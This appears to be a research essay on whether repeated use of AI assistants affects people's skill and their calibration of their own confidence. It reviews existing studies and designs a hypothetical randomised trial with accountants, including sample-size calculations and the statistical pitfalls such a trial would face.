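In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. In each wave, participants worked on four maths problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints, and could consult ChatGPT. The share of participants who used AI every day rose from 52% in the first wave to 96% in the last.

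Hümmer and colleagues report a "widening" gap between belief and performance. The widening is from easy problems to hard ones, not over six months of AI use. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 47.8% as the problems got harder, and the gap reached 34.6 percentage points on the hardest one. People generally overestimate themselves more on hard tasks, as Moore and Healy explain, so a group that had never used AI might well show the same pattern.

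A gap that grew from wave to wave would not show that using ChatGPT had widened it either, because some participants left between waves and others joined. Suppose all 21 people in the first wave had a gap of 10 points. If ten of them left and twelve people with a gap of 30 points joined, the average gap would rise to about 20 points, although nobody's own gap had changed. The study also had no comparison group, and by the last wave every participant used ChatGPT.

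Even the 47.8% figure for the hardest problem is uncertain, because with 23 people it is compatible with a true share from about 29% to 67%. Hümmer and colleagues asked only people who had used ChatGPT for a problem whether they believed a solution was correct, but took accuracy from the answers that participants submitted. The belief and accuracy figures may therefore describe partly different people. They ran no significance tests, call their results exploratory, and say that causal claims need randomised trials.

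Repetition alone can change people's confidence, which is another reason to have a comparison group. In Colombatto and colleagues' second experiment on event planning, people's confidence in their own planning fell slightly from one event to the next, at about the same rate with and without AI advice. If the researchers had followed only the people who saw advice, they might have attributed the fall to the advice.

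### A semester of coursework

University exams are natural withdrawal tests because students who use AI for their assignments usually have to take exams without it. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning in Critical Thinking Tasks*, Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati studied 68 students in a research methods course. The students could use AI for their weekly assignments if they reported it, and they took three midterm exams without assistance.

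Students who had not used AI outscored users by 8.4 points on the first exam, 4.1 on the second and 1.8 on the third. Only the first difference was statistically significant. Among the 23 students who used AI at some point, the seven heaviest users scored 7 to 8 points below the lighter users on all three exams.

Park and colleagues suggest that most students learned to use AI without harming their learning, helped by exams that showed them what they could do alone. That would be encouraging evidence that such feedback helps. But they counted anyone who had used AI on even one earlier assignment as a user, and the lighter users had mostly stopped by the end of term, so the gap may have narrowed because most "users" were hardly using AI any more.

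The students also chose whether to use AI, so the heaviest users may have been weaker from the start. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who were less confident about doing fractions without AI asked for complete answers more often and scored lower on the test. Park and colleagues do not report what scores the students expected or how confident they were, so their results cannot show whether the students' self-assessment improved.

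Using AI for homework could mislead students about their own ability. According to Contractor and Reyes, Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised homework scores and lowered exam performance. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. A student who judged her ability by her homework marks would think she was improving while she was getting worse. She could become overconfident even if she was as good as ever at interpreting her marks. However, Contractor and Reyes describe only the scores, not what the students believed about their ability.

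Experts may also lose skill. Maier and colleagues cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in which experienced endoscopists detected fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without AI after months of working with it. The AI analysed images and was not a conversational assistant. A doctor would rarely learn about the growths she had missed, so she would have little reason to lower her opinion of her own skill.

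### The missing combination

The following table includes the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which flattering conversations did not significantly raise people's general self-ratings.

| Study | Length of AI use | Unaided performance tested? | Confidence or self-rated ability measured? | Comparison group without AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Minutes | Yes, immediately | None reported | Yes, randomised |
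| Maier and colleagues | One session | Yes, immediately | Predicted score and confidence in each answer | Yes, randomised |
| Contractor and Reyes | One session | Yes, immediately and a week later | Self-rated knowledge and estimated score | Yes, randomised |
| Bastani and colleagues | Maths practice | Yes, in an exam | Whether students recognised their loss | Yes, randomised |
| Cruces and colleagues | One task | Yes, on the same problem | None among the main findings | Yes, randomised |
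| Yu and colleagues | Up to four tasks | Only time and effort when working alone | Predicted time and effort | Yes, randomised |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | No | General self-ratings | Yes, randomised |
| Rani and colleagues | Four weeks | Yes, before and after AI use | Confidence collected, but calibration not in the main results | No |
| Hümmer and colleagues | About six months | No, ChatGPT was available | Belief that the solution was correct | No |
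| Park and colleagues (course study) | One semester | Yes, in three exams | None reported | Yes, but students chose for themselves |

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to use AI repeatedly, tested them without it, and asked them to estimate how likely they were to be right. Maier and colleagues came closest but studied a single session. Some longer experiments lack a group without AI. For example, Contractor and Reyes mention a 12-week chess training programme in which researchers compared two ways of delivering AI tips.

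Claims that AI use erodes metacognition, or people's thinking about their own thinking, go beyond the evidence. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, by Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), shows how little evidence there was until recently. They collected 937 papers, of which 584 were empirical, but only 21 of those were about AI. They looked only for harms, did not assess the quality of the studies, and finished their search in August 2025, before most of the experiments in the table appeared. Their abstract describes the erosion of higher-order thinking by AI as "hypothesized", a qualification that others could easily omit when citing the review.

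Žnidarič and colleagues also found that the research on AI relies overwhelmingly on self-reports. That is a particular problem for this question, because a person who has become worse at judging her own ability can't reliably report whether it has declined. An accountant who says that AI has weakened her grasp of tax law might be right, or she might be underrating herself after a year of comparing her own drafts with the assistant's, and only testing her without the assistant could show which.

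## A study that could detect lasting harm to calibration

To find out whether repeated use makes people worse at judging their own ability, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use an assistant for months and others to do something else, then test both groups without the assistant and ask them how likely each of their answers is to be right. They would first need to define the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated, which here is the difference in unaided calibration between the two groups after a specified period of use and a specified delay.

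*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a template that helps show whether a claim is precise enough. The claim should fit into one sentence giving the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. "AI makes people overconfident" leaves out most of these details. An invented result that includes them all is "Among accountants answering inheritance-tax questions, six months with an assistant raised the unaided calibration gap by 5 points (95% interval 1.5 to 8.5), compared with six months of practice without AI."

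### The delayed effect and the immediate effect

Trattner defines two quantities for studies of people who check online claims with AI. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is about what earlier practice changes later:

delayed effect = later unaided accuracy after AI practice − later unaided accuracy after another activity

The Tool-Removal Cost is about what the tool contributes now, among people who have already practised with it:

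immediate effect = accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it

A large immediate effect can be followed by any delayed effect. For example, people may do much better with the tool and still learn a lot from using it.

In Trattner's invented example of the delayed effect, people later get 70% right after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after no extra practice. The delayed effect of AI practice is therefore zero compared with ordinary practice and +10 points compared with no extra practice. A researcher who made only the first comparison would correctly report that AI left people no better off than ordinary practice did, while one who made only the second would correctly report that practising with AI taught them something.

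The same definitions work for the calibration gap (mean confidence minus mean accuracy). Suppose the three groups also differ in confidence:

| Earlier practice | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With AI | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| Without AI | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| None | 60% | 72% | +12 |

With these figures, practice with AI raises the gap by 4 points compared with ordinary practice and lowers it by 4 points compared with no practice. Whether the assistant appears to harm or improve calibration therefore depends only on the comparison group.

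The immediate effect on the gap can differ again. If the people who practised with AI get 90% right with the tool and are 92% confident, their gap is only +2 points, and they would look well calibrated in any study that never tested them without it.

The average gap can also miss a change, because an assistant that agrees with everyone could push people's gaps in opposite directions. Researchers should therefore compare the groups on the spread of their gaps as well as the mean. For metacognitive sensitivity, the delayed effect is the difference between groups in the area under the type 2 ROC curve.

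### Building the study

Suppose the researchers recruit accountants and choose an area that few of them handle at work, such as inheritance tax. The accountants can keep using AI for their ordinary work, which should make them more willing to join. The researchers can also include a group that gets no practice, which would be impossible with questions accountants answer every day. But the study would measure only the effect of using an assistant in one new area, on people who probably already use one for other work.

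Everyone begins with a supervised test of 20 open questions, without AI. They predict their score before the test, state after each answer the probability that it is correct, and estimate their total at the end. The researchers then assign them at random to one of four activities, for two half-hour sessions a week over six months:

- practice questions with an ordinary assistant available
- the same questions with an assistant that asks for the user's own answer and confidence before it replies
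- the same questions with tax manuals and no AI
- an unrelated course that takes the same amount of time

The main comparison is between the ordinary assistant and the manuals, because an assistant usually replaces some other way of doing the work. Comparing the assistant with the unrelated course tests whether using it is worse than not working on the subject at all. If people do better with the assistant that asks first, the researchers will know that the whole arrangement helps but not why, because it changes several things at once, including how much effort people make, as Trattner points out about a similar pair of conditions.

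All three practice groups should learn the correct answers to the same few questions. Otherwise, the effect of different feedback could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Participants should not see a summary of their own calibration until the study ends, because a single summary improved calibration in the early training experiments.

Six months is a reasonable minimum length for the study. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed Chinese secondary-school students after they started using AI. The estimated harm to monthly exam scores was small in the first month and grew to 20% of the average score after about six months. The harm to entrance exam scores took about two years to reach its full size, and those exams cover several years of material. If self-assessment changes about as slowly as skill, a study of a few weeks could miss most of the change.

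Participants given an assistant may differ in how much they use it and what they use it for, so the researchers should log every request. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, 61% of the students who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both, according to chat logs. The main analysis should still compare the groups as assigned. Comparing heavy and light users could be misleading because weaker or less confident people may choose to use the assistant more.

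#### Surprise tests during the six months

On a few random dates, the researchers switch the assistant off for some questions and leave it on for others. They tell participants at the start that this will sometimes happen, but not when, because people who knew the date might practise alone beforehand, which would hide the effect of relying on the assistant.

The study should present questions with and without the assistant in random order. Trattner describes a study of 552 American adults in which people judged four claims with AI and then four without. Accuracy fell by 19.4 percentage points between the two sets in one AI group and 27.7 in the other. Because the unaided claims always came last, tiredness or something learned from the earlier claims could have affected the drop.

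These surprise tests also give people practice in working alone, and may remind them how little they can do without help. To check for these effects, the researchers can give the tests to a random half of each group. The other half then shows the effect of six months of uninterrupted use.

#### The delayed test

Participants take the main test two weeks after the last session, with new questions and no AI, and a second test three months later. Trattner suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days but warns that a test after one week cannot show that an effect lasts for months. Between the last session and the tests, all four groups should have the same access to AI.

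Researchers should supervise the tests, because participants who use AI on them could hide a loss of calibration. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), students in a programming course took a delayed test on paper during their final exam, about six weeks after a lesson on using AI. Online tests are riskier. Cruces and colleagues estimate, based partly on sudden jumps in answer length, that 13% of the people in their group without AI used it anyway. If 13% of the assistant group did the same on a test where people score 60% alone and 90% with AI, the group's average accuracy would rise by 3.9 points. Unless confidence rose too, this would hide most of a 5-point increase in the gap between confidence and accuracy.

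Each set of questions should also serve as the baseline test for some people and the final test for others, because a harder test produces a larger gap between confidence and accuracy even if nobody has changed. Without this rotation, the researchers could still compare the groups on the final test, but they couldn't tell whether anyone's calibration had worsened since the start.

#### Payment and model versions

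The researchers should ask participants for "the probability that your answer is correct". Trattner notes that a slider from "guessing" to "certain" is not automatically a probability scale, even if someone later converts it to percentages.

Payment gives people a reason to report what they believe. Under a rule based on the Brier score, a person might earn $1 for each answer, minus the squared error of the stated probability. Overstating confidence by 20 points costs only 4 cents on average, too little for most people to care about. If the researchers instead pay up to $50 for one randomly chosen answer, the same exaggeration costs an average of $2 when that answer is chosen. They can pay in chances of winning a prize instead of cash, so that people who dislike risk don't move their answers towards 50%.

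On open questions, a person can exploit this rule by writing nonsense, claiming 0% confidence and collecting the full amount. Adding an equally large payment for each right answer prevents this, because an honest attempt then always pays at least as well on average as nonsense.

Companies often replace their models, so the researchers must either freeze one version or record every change. Freezing makes the result easier to interpret, but after six months the assistant may be much worse than the one participants use at work. If the researchers allow updates, they measure the effect of a changing assistant. In either case, they should save the assistant's answers and track its error rate, because an assistant that is nearly always right gives people little practice in spotting its mistakes.

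### How many people the study needs

Suppose a difference of 5 points in the average gap is the smallest one worth detecting. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the measured gap / 5²

The variance comes from real differences in how overconfident people are and from luck on the test. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is only an assumption, they contribute 15² = 225. Luck contributes 65 × 35 / 20, or about 114, for someone who gets 65% of 20 questions right on average. The total is about 339, so the study would need 213 people per group. If the standard deviation of the real differences were 20 points instead, it would need 323 per group.

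The accountancy study must recruit more people than it needs for the analysis, because some will drop out or fail attention checks. In the four-week study of news judgments by Rani and colleagues, 36% of recruits did so. At that rate, the accountancy study would have to recruit 334 people per group, or 1,336 in all. Even with enough people, the groups may not be comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. For example, if the least confident accountants drop out of the group using manuals but stay in the group using the assistant, the final groups will differ even if the assistant has no effect.

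Longer tests and a baseline both reduce the numbers. The following figures assume that people's true gaps at the start and the end correlate at 0.8:

| Design | Finishing, per group | Recruited, per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 questions, no baseline | 213 | 334 |
| 40 questions, no baseline | 177 | 278 |
| 20 questions, with a baseline test of the same length | 153 | 240 |
| 40 questions, with a baseline test of the same length | 105 | 165 |

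Without a baseline, the study would need at least 142 people per group, however long the test, because longer tests reduce the effect of luck but not the real differences between people. The table assumes that researchers adjust for the baseline in a regression. If they instead subtracted each person's first gap from the last one, the 20-question study would need 200 people per group, because the luck in both tests would add up.

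These calculations are for one comparison and one measure. The 2026 guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, which would raise the requirement from 213 to 361 people per group. Showing that an assistant does no meaningful harm is a separate task. If there were truly no effect, a study with 213 per group would have about a 75% chance of ruling out a difference of 5 points in either direction.

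Sensitivity is harder to measure. Someone who gets 13 of 20 questions right provides 91 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the area under the curve calculated from them is typically off by about 0.13. With 213 people per group, the smallest difference between groups that the study could reliably detect is about 0.035. That minimum would be larger if people's true sensitivity varies.

### When people will not give up AI

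METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble recruiting people to work without AI. It was following up the earlier research in which software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In the new study, 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. An increasing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. METR concluded that its estimates were unreliable.

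METR notes that assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce the problem of missing tasks but make it even harder to recruit developers. That would be a serious problem for a study of calibration, because the people who refuse to work without an assistant may be the ones it has affected most.

#### Encouraging some people to use it

Researchers can instead leave everyone free to use AI and randomly encourage some people to use it more. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, did this with a course assistant at a Chilean university that did not allow restricting access. Emails to a random third of 303 econometrics students raised the share who used the assistant by 11 percentage points, from 51% in the group without the emails. The emails had no detectable effect on midterm grades.

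Researchers estimate the effect of exposure on people who responded to the encouragement by dividing the encouragement's effect on the outcome by its effect on exposure. Gallegos's emails raised midterm grades by 0.053 standard deviations and awareness of the assistant by 21.3 percentage points. The estimated effect of awareness is therefore 0.25 standard deviations, but its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 1.3.

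The main weakness of encouragement is that it gives imprecise estimates. If AI use changes the gap by 5 points but encouragement changes use for only 11% of people, the groups will differ by 0.55 points on average. Detecting that difference would take about 17,600 people per group, compared with 213 for a 5-point difference.

The calculation also requires that the encouragement affect calibration only by changing students' use of the assistant. That is less plausible for confidence than for grades, because an email about how helpful an assistant is could make students more confident even if they never use the assistant. The calculation further requires that the encouragement not lead anyone to use the assistant less. Even if both conditions hold, the result does not measure the effect on people who would have used the assistant anyway or would never use it.

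In Gallegos's second trial, 95% of the students who received no emails already used some AI tool for studying, so few could have been persuaded to start. The emails advised students on how to use the course assistant as a tutor. They raised exposure to this advice by 58 percentage points and final-exam grades by 0.22 standard deviations, even though 35% of the other students also came across the advice, about half of them through classmates. Where nearly everyone uses AI, researchers may do better to randomise advice on how to use it, such as writing down an answer before asking the AI. If exposure differed by 58 percentage points between groups and the advice had a 5-point effect on those exposed, they would need about 630 people per group.

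Employers can create larger differences in use by giving the tool to only some of their staff. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that Alibaba did this at random among its customer-service agents. The researchers used the random access to estimate the effect of actual use, because agents with high customer ratings might choose to use the assistant less. But employees without access can still open a chatbot on their own phones. If actual use differs by 70 percentage points between the groups, as Cruces and colleagues estimated in their experiment, the number of people needed rises from 213 to about 435.

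#### Introducing it at different times

An accounting firm could give its offices an assistant in random order over a year. The offices still waiting would show how calibration changes without it. This works if staff don't change their behaviour in anticipation and the offices don't influence each other. People in the same office tend to be alike, which lowers precision. With ten people per office and 5% of the variation between offices, the study would need 45% more people to make up for this. The main drawback is that the comparison group shrinks and finally disappears, so the study couldn't detect slow effects.

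*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) shows how past records can help researchers compare whole groups. The researchers used exam results from earlier classes to check whether scores had changed more in classes with AI than in classes without it. AI raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Few universities or firms have comparable records of confidence, so a calibration study would have to start collecting them well before AI is introduced.

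People usually choose when to start using AI, and Strömberg and colleagues used differences in starting dates among 26,811 students over 30 months. They assumed that, without AI, the exam scores of students who took it up would have changed in the same way as those of students who never did. Before adoption, the two groups' scores followed almost the same course and differed by only about 0.2%, which supports the assumption. However, the students reported their own starting dates. Teachers had told them to check the registration dates in their AI tools, but the researchers could not tell whether they had. A student might also have taken up AI while losing interest in school, which could itself lower scores, although large falls were extremely rare among students who were not using AI.

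The assumption of matching paths is harder to defend for calibration, because confidence can influence the decision to start using AI. In the event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people asked for advice more often when they felt unsure. If accountants tend to take up an assistant after a month of unusual self-doubt, their confidence would probably recover even without it, and the recovery would look like an effect of AI.

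Guessing the starting date from people's work creates another error. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, examine a study that dated researchers' adoption of AI by their first paper with an abstract that looked AI-written. If a detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

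1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a 20% chance of being flagged, the chance that a month contains at least one flagged paper is 20% with one paper and 67% with five. The first flagged paper, which is taken to mark when a researcher started using AI, therefore tends to fall in a busy month. The months before it contain no flagged papers by definition, so they are less productive on average. In a simple version of the model, this makes output appear to rise by 25% after adoption even if AI has no effect. When Renault and colleagues simulated researchers whose output AI did not change, the usual test found an increase in 99.8% of cases. An accounting firm should therefore take starting dates from its licence records rather than from the first memo that sounds AI-written.

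#### Switching people back and forth

In a crossover study, everyone spends one period with the assistant and one without, in random order. Each accountant is compared with herself, so stable differences between people don't affect the result. With 20 questions per test and the same assumptions as before, this design would need about 100 people in total, compared with 426 for a study with two separate groups.

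That saving depends on the first period not affecting the second, but the study is looking for an effect that lasts. Suppose six months of use permanently raises the gap by 5 points. Accountants who start without the assistant show the full increase when they get it. Those who start with it show no difference between their two periods, because the increase remains after they stop. The average difference is 2.5 points, half the true effect, and detecting it would take about 400 people.

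In a crossover study, a break between the periods helps only if the effect fades during it, which means the effect wasn't lasting. Rani and colleagues saw signs of such a recovery, since unaided accuracy fell more right after people had used the chatbot than at the start of the next session two weeks later. Crossovers suit short-lived effects. For lasting ones, the safest comparison uses only the first period, which gives up the advantage of comparing people with themselves.

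#### Following people without assigning anything

A panel study tests the same people repeatedly and records how much they use AI. A within-person model then checks whether someone's gap is larger than usual after months of heavier use than usual:

gap = person's usual level + month's average effect + b × earlier use + error

The first term removes anything stable about a person, such as a tendency to boast, and the second removes changes that affect everyone. The estimate of b is still biased if anything else changes along with a person's use. For example, moving to a harder job may lead an accountant to use the assistant more and to misjudge her work more often. Lower confidence may also lead to more use instead of following from it.

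The model works only if the same people come back and their AI use varies. Neither condition was reliably met at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, where Hümmer and colleagues surveyed a changing group and nearly everyone used AI daily by the end. The share who felt able to check solutions to difficult problems rose from 85.7% to 91.4% and then fell to 68.1%. The share may have fallen because some people lost confidence or because less confident people joined.

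Lasting harm is especially hard to detect with such a model, because it would depend on a person's total past use of AI. That total can only rise over time, like age, experience and the number of tests taken. If everyone uses AI about equally often, their totals rise together, and the model cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of time passing.

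## How to read a change in calibration

Suppose the six-month study of accountants produces these averages on its tests without AI:

| Group | Test | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant users | Before | 70% | 65% | +5 |
| Assistant users | After | 72% | 60% | +12 |
| Controls | Before | 70% | 65% | +5 |
| Controls | After | 71% | 66% | +5 |

The users' gap grew by 7 points while the controls' gap stayed the same. Comparing the two groups' changes in confidence and in accuracy shows where the 7 points came from:

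growth in gap = (2 − 1) − (−5 − 1) = 1 + 6

Of the seven points, one comes from confidence and six come from accuracy, which fell among users and rose slightly among controls. "AI made accountants overconfident" would be a true but misleading summary, because the users got worse at inheritance tax without noticing, while their confidence rose barely more than the controls' did.

If the users had instead finished with 78% confidence and 66% accuracy, their gap would also be +12, but all 7 points would come from higher confidence, since they would be as accurate as the controls.

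The two results call for different remedies. Users who have come to overrate themselves need to see how their stated confidence compares with their results, and more practice would help them little. Users who have lost skill need practice without the assistant. Persuading them to lower their confidence from 72% to 65% would bring the gap back to +5, but they would still get 40% of the questions wrong.

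Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, give a reason to expect that people will not notice their loss of skill. People who keep doing a task with an AI assistant do less of the thinking themselves but still get good results, so they may not realize they are out of practice, as they would if they had given up the task altogether. A surgeon whose AI-assisted operations keep succeeding may never wonder how well she would operate alone. The argument is theoretical, and Macnamara and colleagues present it as a question for research.

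The six-point difference in accuracy also has two parts. Users lost five points, and they missed the one point that the controls gained. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the first kind of harm "deskilling" and the second "never-skilling". The case of the Turkish students who practised maths with GPT-4 is closer to never-skilling, since they were learning new material. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, they did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse on the exam.

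The decomposition is arithmetic and does not show what users were thinking. Some may have noticed that they were slipping and lowered their confidence, while others became more confident for no good reason, and the two changes could nearly cancel out in the average. Each part also has a margin of error. With 200 people per group and 20 questions per test, luck on the questions alone would make the six-point difference in accuracy uncertain by about 3 points either way.

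### False alarms

#### Choosing people by how overconfident they were

A 2007 study of children shows how easily the choice of groups can create an effect. Researchers asked children to predict how many words they would remember from a list, then tested them on several lists. The children who overestimated most seemed to improve more, or decline less, than the others. This became well-known evidence that overconfidence helps children learn.

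In *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* (2026), Mengqi Hu and colleagues repeated the study with 30 children aged six to eight and found the same pattern. But the highly overconfident children started with lower scores, and on the later lists they remembered only as well as the other group.

The trouble is that the first score enters both measurements. Suppose a child's memory never changes, so that her score on each list is her true ability plus luck:

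overconfidence = prediction − ability − luck on first list

improvement = luck on later list − luck on first list

A child who has bad luck on the first list looks more overconfident and then seems to improve more. The same regression to the mean distorts the usual Dunning-Kruger chart, but here it looks like change over time.

APS's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All* describes two ways Hu and colleagues confirmed this. They simulated 1,000 children whose overconfidence had no effect on learning, and the 2007 analysis still showed a benefit. They also randomly assigned 64 children to be told that a device on their heads had measured their memory as excellent or poor. The false feedback affected the children's confidence but not how their recall changed from list to list. When Hu and colleagues ignored the random assignment and sorted the same children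 by the 2007 method, overconfidence again appeared to help.

The same mistake can make AI use look harmful. Under the assumptions used to plan the accountancy study, luck causes about a third of the variation in people's measured gaps. If the average gap is +15 and a firm follows only the accountants who measured zero, their average on the next test will be about +5 even if nobody has changed. The firm would conclude that its best-calibrated staff were becoming overconfident. If it followed only the most overconfident staff, it would conclude that the assistant was reducing their overconfidence.

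Pairing users with non-users who had the same first result does not solve the problem. *Lord’s Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* explains why, using children's test scores. Suppose people who choose to use AI have an average gap of +15 and the others +5, and we compare only people who measured +10. The users in this comparison tend to have scored higher than usual on the first test, and the non-users lower. On the next test their gaps will average about +12 and +8, so a 4-point difference appears even if AI had no effect. Random assignment prevents this because the groups start with the same true average.

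Researchers can make a related mistake when they try to show that people failed to notice a loss. They might ask users whether their skills have declined, select those who say no, and report that this group's scores fell. *Regressive research* analyses this practice in studies of unconscious thought, where researchers select people who seem unaware of something and then test whether it affected them. In the extreme case, the measure of awareness is as random as a coin toss. It would label half of AI users "unaware", and that half would show the same decline as everyone else. The researchers would report an unnoticed loss even if every user had noticed it.

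#### Different questions and different uses of the scale

If researchers do not rotate the question sets, a harder final test can make slower learning look like a loss of skill. Suppose the second test in the worked example was six points harder than the first. The users' skill would then have risen by one point and the controls' by seven, so the assistant would have slowed the users' learning but not reduced their skill.

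This uncertainty also applies to the Polish endoscopists who detected fewer growths after months of working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods, as questions differ between exams.

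People can also change what they mean by "80% sure." After months of reading an assistant's confident prose, an accountant might write 80% where she used to write 70%, without believing she knows more. If so, her ratings of single answers should rise while her estimate of her total score stays the same. Researchers could also add a few questions on a subject the assistant never helped her with, such as geography. If her ratings rise there too, she has probably changed how she uses the scale or become more confident in general, and practice with tax questions is not the direct cause.

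#### Sensitivity that falls because accuracy fell

Users who lose skill will usually also seem worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the standard signal detection model of a two-choice task, someone who monitors herself perfectly has an area under the type 2 ROC curve of about 0.62 when she gets 65% right, and about 0.58 when she gets 60% right. This 0.04 drop is slightly larger than the smallest difference the planned study could reliably detect, so the study might report a significant decline in self-monitoring when only knowledge of tax law had declined.

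One remedy is to use the control group to estimate how much the area falls when accuracy falls. If the controls' area falls by 0.04 when harder questions lower their accuracy by five points, then lower accuracy is enough to explain the same fall among users who lost five points. This assumes that losing knowledge affects self-monitoring the same way harder questions do, which nobody appears to have checked for assistant users. A fall in sensitivity is more convincing evidence of worse self-monitoring when accuracy has stayed the same.

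A change in how people use the confidence scale can also change the area. When Rahnev recoded people's ratings to be higher on average, the area rose by about half a standard deviation. *The future of metacognition research* describes the area as unaffected by a general tendency to give high or low ratings, but this is true only in theory.

#### Effects of being asked

Asking people how sure they are can change how well they do. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) briefly showed students two squares of dots and asked which had more. In an experiment with 40 students, accuracy was 79% when they only chose a side, 71% when they chose from options such as "definitely left" and "maybe left", and 80% when they chose a side first and then rated their confidence. Other studies of confidence ratings made after each answer have found small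 gains, small losses or no effect.

The wording of confidence ratings may also matter. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), Double and Birney report that a rating unrelated to the task changed performance if it contained the word "confident", and that rephrasing confidence ratings without the word removed the effect. After each answer, the planned study asks for "the probability that your answer is correct", which therefore seems safer than asking how confident people are.

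If both groups answer the same questions about confidence, any effect of the questions that is the same in both groups cancels out. But the effect may differ between them. Regular ratings could remind assistant users to think about what they know, which controls working from manuals have to do anyway. The ratings would then partly reduce the harm the study was meant to measure.

#### People who leave

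Dropout can create a difference between groups or hide one. In METR's developer study, some people were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If self-doubting accountants drop out of the control group, the assistant users' gap will look less alarming than it should. If they drop out of the assistant group, it will look more alarming than it should.

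The more people drop out of a study, the more easily dropout alone could account for its result. Suppose the 7-point difference comes from the people who stayed, and 10% of each group left. For the true average effect to be zero, gaps would have to have grown by 63 points less among the users who left than among the controls who left, which is hardly believable. If 36% left, as in the four-week study of news judgments, a difference of about 12 points would be enough. Trattner recommends reporting how the conclusion changes under such assumptions, and warns that the problem can exist even when dropout rates are similar in the two groups.

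### False reassurance

Opposite errors can cancel out to give an average gap of zero, either between people or within one person's answers, as they did for user D in the earlier worked example. Averaging the size of each person's gap, ignoring its direction, would reveal errors that cancel out between people, but luck inflates this figure. A perfectly calibrated person who gets 65% of questions right on average will typically show a gap of 8 or 9 points, in either direction, on a 20-question test. Researchers should therefore compare the figure between groups rather than expect it to be zero. They should also calculate the gap separately for each topic, in case people are too sure about trusts and not sure enough about gifts.

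People also often take false comfort from a non-significant result. In the fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who had practised with the plain assistant had 0.80 times the odds of answering correctly on the unaided test, compared with people who had practised alone (95% interval 0.42 to 1.51). For someone with a 65% chance of solving a problem after practising alone, this interval corresponds to a chance of between 44% and 74% after practising with the assistant. The experiment therefore could not rule out a large loss of skill.

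To claim that an assistant does no meaningful harm, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. The usual test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the chosen limits. Intervals from −1 to +4 and from −3 to +9 both include zero, so neither result is statistically significant. With limits of 5 points either way, the first interval supports the claim, but the second leaves the question open because it extends past +5.

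A stable gap can also mislead. Suppose users and controls both begin and end with a gap of +20 points. The assistant did not worsen calibration during the study, but both groups are still badly overconfident. If the participants had already used AI every day for two years, that use may have caused some of the gap. A six-month randomised study of experienced users can measure only the effect of the additional six months. People who already report 95% confidence will also look stable, because they have little room to rise on a scale that ends at 100%.

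### What each pattern of results supports

The table below shows how to interpret the most informative patterns. All changes are relative to a randomly assigned comparison group, and "flat" means the researchers have shown the change to be too small to matter. The fourth column refers to the second test, three months after the first.

| Confidence | Unaided accuracy | Sensitivity | Three months later | Reading |
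| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Lasts | Rising self-regard. This is harm if people were calibrated or overconfident before |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Lasts | A benefit if people were underconfident before and did not overshoot |
| Flat | Down | Flat, or down as accuracy predicts | Lasts | Skill loss, or skill not gained, that people did not notice |
| Flat | Down | Any | Recovers | Temporary reliance, tiredness or lack of practice |
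| Up | Down | Any | Lasts | Lost or missing skill together with rising self-regard, the most harmful combination |
| Down | Down by as much | Flat, or down as accuracy predicts | Either | Lost or missing skill that people did notice. Calibration is intact |
| Up | Up by as much | Any | Lasts | Learning that people recognised |
| Flat | Up | Any | Lasts | Learning that people did not recognise. It reduces overconfidence or adds to underconfidence |
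| Down | Flat | Flat | Lasts | A useful correction if people were overconfident before, otherwise a needless loss of confidence |
| Flat | Flat | Down | Lasts | Worse recognition of one's own mistakes, which the average gap misses |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Lasts | No meaningful effect of this use on this task |

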